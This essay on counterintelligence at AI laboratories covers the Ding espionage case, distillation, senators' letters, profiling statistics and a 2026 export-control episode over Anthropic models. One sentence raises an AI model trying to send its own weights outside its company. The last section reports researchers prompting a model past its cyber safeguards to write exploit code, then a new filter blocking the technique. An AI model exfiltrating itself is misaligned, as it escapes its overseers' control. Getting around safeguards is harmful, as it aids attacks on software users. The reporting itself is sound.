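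Gladstone AI lists public cases to show that its concern is justified. A Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' cloud data, and a former Google engineer took trade secrets. None of these cases was a theft of a leading model's weights. The Google case is the best documented, and the courts have tested it.

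### The Ding case

Prosecutors indicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, in March 2024, and in February 2025 they expanded the charges to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. A jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 in January 2026 after an 11-day trial. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then began founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

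The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They were valuable, but the department didn't mention model weights when it described them. An FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", and called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

On August 20, 2026, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found the evidence insufficient. The prosecution's best evidence of a tie to the state was Ding's application to a government-sponsored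 talent program in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing power. He applied in late 2023, months after the uploads ended. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing the theft convictions. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions don't conflict with the August ruling, because a company can profit from stolen secrets without the Chinese government being involved.

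The case supports part of the argument for counterintelligence, because an insider at one of the world's richest technology companies copied secret files for almost a year while arranging to work for a competitor. It gives much less support to the claims about Chinese staff in general. Ding is a Chinese citizen, but the Justice Department describes him as an ambitious man pitching to investors, not as someone whose family the MSS had threatened. The bulk uploads and the undisclosed second career set him apart from other Chinese engineers at Google. A company that monitored all its employees for such conduct could have caught him without treating his colleagues as suspects.

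### Distillation, and what silence proves

American officials have since accused Chinese developers of a different kind of copying called distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model so that it learns to imitate the rival. In April 2026 the White House said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American systems on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, repeated the accusation to the House Intelligence Committee in testimony published as *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*.

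Distillation requires many accounts and a way to hide who controls them, but no spy or access to the weights. The defenses Feith lists are therefore identity checks on customers, limits on use and detection of coordinated accounts. Vetting employees would not help prevent distillation. Distillation is also another possible explanation when a Chinese model performs suspiciously like an American one.

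Aschenbrenner forecast that the key breakthroughs for AGI would leak to China by June 2026. That date has passed, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether he was right. Ding's uploads concerned computing infrastructure and ended more than a year before the forecast. Distillation copies what a model does, not the secret methods used to build it, so even a proven distillation campaign would not be the leak Aschenbrenner predicted. In April 2025, Harris and Harris in effect declared the forecast fulfilled by telling readers to assume that China already had every algorithmic secret, but this was an assumption, not a finding.

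The progress of Chinese laboratories doesn't settle the question either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's best publicly available model on many tests. Harris and Harris credit three simple techniques in an earlier DeepSeek model with making training more than ten times as efficient, and say these are the sort of advantage American laboratories develop in private. But DeepSeek published the techniques, and Harris and Harris themselves cite its models as proof of "significant, independent progress" in China. This makes it harder to infer theft from a Chinese laboratory catching up.

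In 2026, the people with the most reason to publicize a theft of model weights were still describing one as a possibility. Feith opened his testimony by asking the committee to imagine a future war in which China used a frontier model stolen from an American laboratory. In their letters that April, the senators explained what a theft would mean "if this occurs". Neither Feith nor the senators cited a case in which China had stolen a leading model's weights.

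That silence is very weak evidence against a single theft. Even when someone detects a theft, the company may keep it quiet to protect its reputation, and an intelligence agency may do so to protect its sources. If a theft has only a one in ten chance of becoming public, someone who thought it 50% likely that China had stolen a particular model's weights should still think it about 47% likely after hearing nothing.

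The absence of a public case is stronger evidence against the whistleblowers' claim that states steal weights "regularly". If there had been 20 thefts, each with the same one in ten chance of becoming public, the chance that all 20 stayed secret would be about 12%. The real chance could be higher, since a method that hides one theft may hide them all. Still, the more widespread the alleged spying, the more surprising it is that no case has become public. Spies' ability to hide thefts also isn't a reason to believe in thefts for which there is no other evidence.

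### The letters to nine companies

On April 29, 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The standard text of the letters, published in Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), cites "an April 2025 report" without naming Gladstone and repeats the claim that the MSS targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of national policy.

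The senators' letter to the companies left out the footnote, which disclosed that the ethnicity claim came from unnamed former officers and that public sources put more weight on nationality. It also left out the praise for Chinese researchers, the constitutional difficulties and the proposal to make it easier to employ foreigners. The senators strengthened the claim about pressure on ethnic Chinese. Harris and Harris had described such pressure abroad in general and called it a direct concern for AI, but had not documented a case of it against anyone at a leading laboratory. The senators wrote that China runs pressure campaigns against ethnic Chinese "who work on frontier AI."

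Most of the nine questions would be reasonable to ask any company with valuable secrets. The senators ask how the company vets staff and detects insider threats, how many people have privileged access to the weights, and whether it would tell the government about a theft. They also ask what it would do if one of its own AI models tried to send the weights outside the company.

Two of the questions single out Chinese citizens. One is how many nationals of the People's Republic of China (PRC) the company employs, how many of them can access the weights, and how that number has changed. The other is which roles, if any, are closed to PRC nationals because they are too sensitive. Neither is about ancestry, so the letters don't demand ethnic profiling, but they introduce these questions about citizenship with a claim about ethnicity, and the two don't match. The count would leave out the American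 citizens of Chinese descent whom the ministry supposedly targets, and would include Chinese citizens with nobody left in China to threaten.

The question about closed roles is also hard for the companies to answer because, as the Times had noted of OpenAI, the law forbids rejecting people over their nationality. A company that listed closed roles might be supplying evidence for a discrimination suit, but answering "none" might look careless to the chairman of a powerful committee. The senators asked for written replies by May 26, 2026. They could have learned more about the risk by asking how each company assesses employees of every nationality for undisclosed outside work or pressure on their relatives.

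Feith came closer to that in his testimony to the House. He called the Ding case a warning, and said that protection against insiders must cover access, behavior, hidden affiliations, unusual activity, and "risk", "while protecting civil liberties and openness." Every item except the vague "risk" concerns what a person can access or has done, and the passage mentions neither ancestry nor citizenship as grounds for suspicion. But he doesn't explain how to protect civil liberties. He also recommends that the government help laboratories with vetting, but doesn't say what the vetters may hold against someone.

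## Critics' replies and the cost of judging by origin, 2024 to 2026

Some critics of the case for counterintelligence object to framing AI as a race with China, and have answered Aschenbrenner by name. Others accept that China spies on American companies but fear that efforts to stop it will lead to profiling of people of Chinese descent. They have argued mostly with Congress and the Justice Department, over cases that had little to do with AI.

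### The objection to race framing

In 2024, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in AI safety read, called *Situational Awareness* both wrong and dangerous. The critic based this argument on securitization theory, which holds that a danger becomes a "security" matter when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and an audience agrees. The audience then accepts measures it would normally refuse. In the critic's example, pollution from a coal plant near a border kills ten people a year in the neighboring country. Nobody expects that country to bomb the plant, though it might well bomb a missile site that had killed five.

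The critic cites the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers handled threats to all of humanity, from atomic weapons to the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that these powers tended to fail when they thought mainly about national survival. The critic says Aschenbrenner thinks the same way, and counts 31 uses of "national security" in his essay against six of "humanity". The critic argues that a government with this outlook will race even without a real competitor and will not trust a treaty.

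One critic challenges Aschenbrenner's claim that a long lead would give developers time for safety. The critic points out that the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed, and doubts that a government would slow down once it saw AI as a matter of survival.

Sears's history is suggestive, but governments may have used the language of national security about the bomb because they were already rivals over it. Atomic weapons could decide wars, whereas no country lost a military advantage by giving up the chemicals that damage ozone. If advanced AI is more like the bomb, changing the language will do little to reduce rivalry.

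The critic also concedes that better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of model weights are useful, and says governments could pursue them through ordinary politics. The essay therefore argues against Aschenbrenner's government project and his framing, but not against most of RAND's measures. It mentions RAND only in passing and does not mention Gladstone.

The critic also does not mention ethnicity or Chinese researchers in American laboratories. The "threatening Other" the critic finds in Aschenbrenner's writing is China as a state. The critic names mass surveillance and detention without trial as measures the public accepted against Islamist terrorism. Someone worried about profiling could build on that example, but the critic does not.

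### Yang's testimony and the China Initiative

John C. Yang, who runs the civil rights organization Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2026 that the party's economic espionage is a "serious and legitimate challenge" and that Congress has a duty to address it (Yang, 2026, *Testimony of John C. Yang*). He therefore rejects the view that Aschenbrenner attributes to OpenAI's HR department, that worrying about such spying is racist. Yang objects to suspicion based on ancestry, and wants investigators to have specific evidence of conduct, not just a "nexus to China," before they open a case. He does not name Aschenbrenner, RAND or Gladstone.

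Yang's main cautionary example is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to fight trade secret theft and economic espionage that benefited China. The Biden administration ended it in 2022. In 2020 a senior official told US attorneys in all 94 districts to bring such cases, though Yang says there was no apparent reason to think the crimes were happening in every district. Prosecutors increasingly charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese affiliations.

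In 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the initiative and found that 19 of them, about a quarter, included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law against stealing trade secrets. It classed 23 of the 77 as "research integrity" cases, so Yang overstates when saying that the vast majority were paperwork cases of this kind. The figure of 19 isn't a count of real spies, because prosecutors sometimes charge suspected spying under other laws, such as wire fraud. Still, although the program was announced as a campaign against espionage and theft, it spent much of its effort on other matters.

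One of the best-known failures came in 2015, before the initiative. As Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018) recounts, FBI agents with assault rifles arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist and naturalized citizen, at his home. Prosecutors said he had emailed China the plans for a secret device called a pocket heater. They dropped the case because the plans were for a different device, which was patented and open to anyone. A security team at an AI laboratory could easily make the same mistake, because engineers routinely exchange technical files and few investigators can tell a secret method from a published one.

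Some lawyers think the initiative has resumed without the name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, said in June 2026 that scrutiny of researchers linked to China had risen sharply, and called it "China Initiative 2.0" (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). He said most of the investigations had not led to charges. His claim is therefore hard to check, because an investigation without charges leaves no court record. Yang asks Congress to require agencies to report how many investigations they open, how many they close without charges and how many end in convictions, which would help outsiders assess such claims.

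### What prosecution figures can show about bias

The figure critics cite most often comes from Andrew Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar. He studied a sample of 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015, inferring their ethnicity from their names. People of Chinese descent made up 17% of those charged up to 2009 and 52% of those charged afterwards. The sample ends three years before the China Initiative began, so the initiative can't explain the rise.

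The rise doesn't prove bias either, because it could mean that more people of Chinese descent were stealing secrets, that investigators were looking harder at them, or both. Kim says he cannot rule out the first. He also cannot rule out a legitimate decision to concentrate on theft for China, which would catch more people of Chinese descent even if every investigator were fair. A survey by CSIS, a Washington think tank, found far more Chinese espionage incidents than incidents involving any other country, though a list of known incidents depends partly on where investigators look.

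Case outcomes are more informative than the number of Chinese defendants, because a higher rate of offending would raise that number but not the share of cases that fail. If prosecutors accept weaker evidence against Chinese defendants, a larger share of those cases will fail than of other cases. In *Red Scare?*, Fang and Li (2021) examined 253 cases with 419 defendants, including some companies. They found that courts and juries cleared defendants with Chinese names more often and convicted them on fewer counts, although their indictments were harsher on average.

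*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) found a similar gap among 276 defendants charged up to 2020. Kim classed defendants as "possibly innocent" if they were never convicted, or were convicted only of offenses such as lying to investigators. This group included 25% of defendants of Chinese descent and 11% of those with Western names. Kim acknowledges that some of the 25% may have been guilty, because prosecutors can drop a case after losing key evidence. Prosecutors may also have charged some suspects early for fear that they would flee to China, but only one of 249 defendants released on bail fled.

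Mulvenon's *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US* criticizes the methods of Kim's original study and concludes that nationality, not ethnicity, is the key variable. Kim's later data partly support him, because court papers or press releases identified about half of the defendants of Chinese descent as foreign nationals. But nationality doesn't explain the failed cases. Among defendants of Chinese descent whom Kim counted as American citizens, the "possibly innocent" share was 31%, higher than for the whole group. That is only about 15 people, and Kim assumed citizenship when the records didn't mention another nationality, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

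The outcome data are moderate evidence that prosecutors accepted weaker cases against people of Chinese descent. The data don't measure how AI companies treat their staff. A company can move someone off a project without proving anything to a jury, so its mistakes would be harder to see.

### Talent against theft

Suspicion would also hurt the laboratories by driving away people they depend on. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up on a sample of 675 authors with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most selective. Of these, 100 had first degrees from Chinese universities and were working or studying at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

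The sample gives no information about newer arrivals, and Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more of China's best students now stay home. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers.

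Sheehan and Zhuang don't compare what Chinese researchers contribute with what spies could steal, and their data can't settle the question, though supporters of open recruitment sometimes take such figures to mean that the researchers contribute more than any spy could steal. Staying in the United States isn't evidence of loyalty, since a spy would stay too, and leaving doesn't suggest theft. One of the ten who left for China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. He took years of expertise with him, but no counterintelligence program would have had grounds to stop him.

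Advocates of tighter security can reply that one stolen set of weights might matter more than years of ordinary work. They may be right, but the case for excluding Chinese researchers also depends on how much it would reduce the chance of theft and how much it would slow the laboratory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that exclusion would set a laboratory back four months and that a theft would make it lose a twelve-month lead. Exclusion would then be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of theft by more than 33 percentage points. If the lead lost were ten years, as it might be in the runaway progress Aschenbrenner expects, a cut of just over three points would be enough.

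Nobody has estimated how much excluding researchers by origin would lower the risk at an AI laboratory that had already taken other precautions. The nearest attempt is the Cato Institute's (2021) study of government and commercial spying. Cato, a libertarian think tank, concluded that the danger from foreign-born spies was too small to justify banning immigration from China, but large enough to justify continuing to exclude potential spies under existing law. The study was done before chatbots made model weights worth stealing, so it may understate the worst case.

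### Three agents among a thousand staff

In a second invented example, a laboratory has 1,000 staff, all of whom can read its most valuable secret. Three hundred are of Chinese origin, and three of those are Chinese agents. A security team that suspects all 300 will be wrong about 297 of them, or 99%. Knowing that an employee is of Chinese origin raises the estimated chance that they are an agent from 0.3% to 1%. A 1% chance is far too low to justify treating someone as a spy, and watching 300 people closely would overwhelm most security teams.

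The company could instead limit access to the 30 people who need the secret for their work, and choose them on that basis alone. There would then be a 91% chance that none of the three agents is among them. The chance would be the same if the agents were Irish Americans paid by China.

Choosing the 30 from the other 700 employees, as an advocate of exclusion might suggest, would remove the remaining 9% risk only because the example puts every agent in the Chinese group. Real intelligence services adapt their recruiting. According to the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, China has broadened its recruiting to people who are not ethnic Chinese, perhaps to complicate American counterintelligence. Such a recruit could more easily fool a company that trusted the 700 because of their origin. The company would do better to vet all 30 closely, which is much more practical than vetting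 1,000.

The method has limits, because an agent may work hard to become one of the 30, and some training methods are useless unless hundreds of engineers know them. Compartmentalization helps protect those training methods, but it hinders research.

### Relatives within reach

The advocates' best answer to the charge of profiling is that the Chinese state itself picks people out by ancestry. Gladstone's evidence came mainly from unnamed officers, but some public evidence now supports the claim. Feng and Tatlow (2026), in *China's other semiconductor "spy" story*, describe documents from a center at Jinan University in Guangzhou that gathers data on overseas Chinese. They say the party uses its political influence network, the "united front", to find top ethnic Chinese talent in the semiconductor industry and win it for China. This is evidence of courting semiconductor engineers, not of coercing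 AI researchers to spy, but it makes it harder to dismiss the claim that Beijing looks for people by ethnicity.

If Chinese officials can threaten an engineer's mother, the engineer faces pressure that most of her colleagues don't, however loyal she is. A company that refuses to consider this leaves her to deal with it alone. Vetting each person's ties appears to address both sides' concerns.

In practice, vetting for family ties would still fall mostly on employees of Chinese origin, and such ties are barely better than ethnicity as a reason for suspicion. Suppose that, in the same laboratory, 200 of the 300 employees of Chinese origin have close relatives in China, as do ten of the other 700. Vetting would flag 210 people, 95% of them of Chinese origin. Even if all three agents were among the 210, the team would be wrong about the other 207 if it treated the flag as a sign of guilt.

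They make more sense as a reason for precautions. A company could prevent the engineer from copying the most valuable files on her own, which would also make her less useful to anyone threatening her. It would have to apply the same rules to an employee with parents in Russia or Iran. Yang says that agencies have denied security clearances over family or financial ties to China more often than over similar ties to other countries, which would mean that the agencies were judging more than the ties themselves.

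If reporting a threat against her mother would end the engineer's career, she has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the company loses its best chance of learning about the threat. Kim similarly argues that prosecuting innocent researchers for misstatements discourages loyal Asian Americans from talking to investigators at all.

Vetting employees' ties does not fully meet Yang's standard. He wants investigations to depend on conduct, which excludes facts such as having a mother in Shanghai. A company could follow that rule for investigations and dismissals while still considering family ties when it assigns work. But losing a place on the most important project penalizes someone who has done nothing wrong, and this would happen most often to Chinese employees. Vetting ties is less unfair and easier to defend than ethnic profiling or a nationality rule, provided that people can see and challenge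 the result, but some unfairness remains.

### The order of June 12, 2026

In June 2026, the United States briefly restricted access to an AI laboratory's models by nationality. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department required a license to provide either version to any foreign person anywhere, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains. Under export law, letting a foreign citizen in San Francisco use controlled technology can count as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the license requirement the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

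*US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, of whom there are many. The order did not single out China, so a British engineer at Anthropic lost access on the same terms as a Chinese one. An American citizen with parents in Shanghai remained eligible.

The government did not give theft by insiders as its reason for the directive. Its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to Amazon researchers who had prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the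 same. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the department's statement when it withdrew the controls referred to "diversion risks". Diversion usually means controlled technology reaching people who should not have it, so officials may have had wider worries, but they did not publicly accuse any Anthropic employee.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. This is weaker evidence against a rule that covers only staff, because employers can check their employees' citizenship.

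Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers to go back to China. The order did not last long enough to test his prediction. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the best American models from Britain, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

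On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed a license, even for foreign citizens inside the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access returned the next day. An American could have used the same technique as easily as a foreigner, and the filter works on every user's requests, regardless of nationality. A defender of the order could still say that it forced a quick repair.
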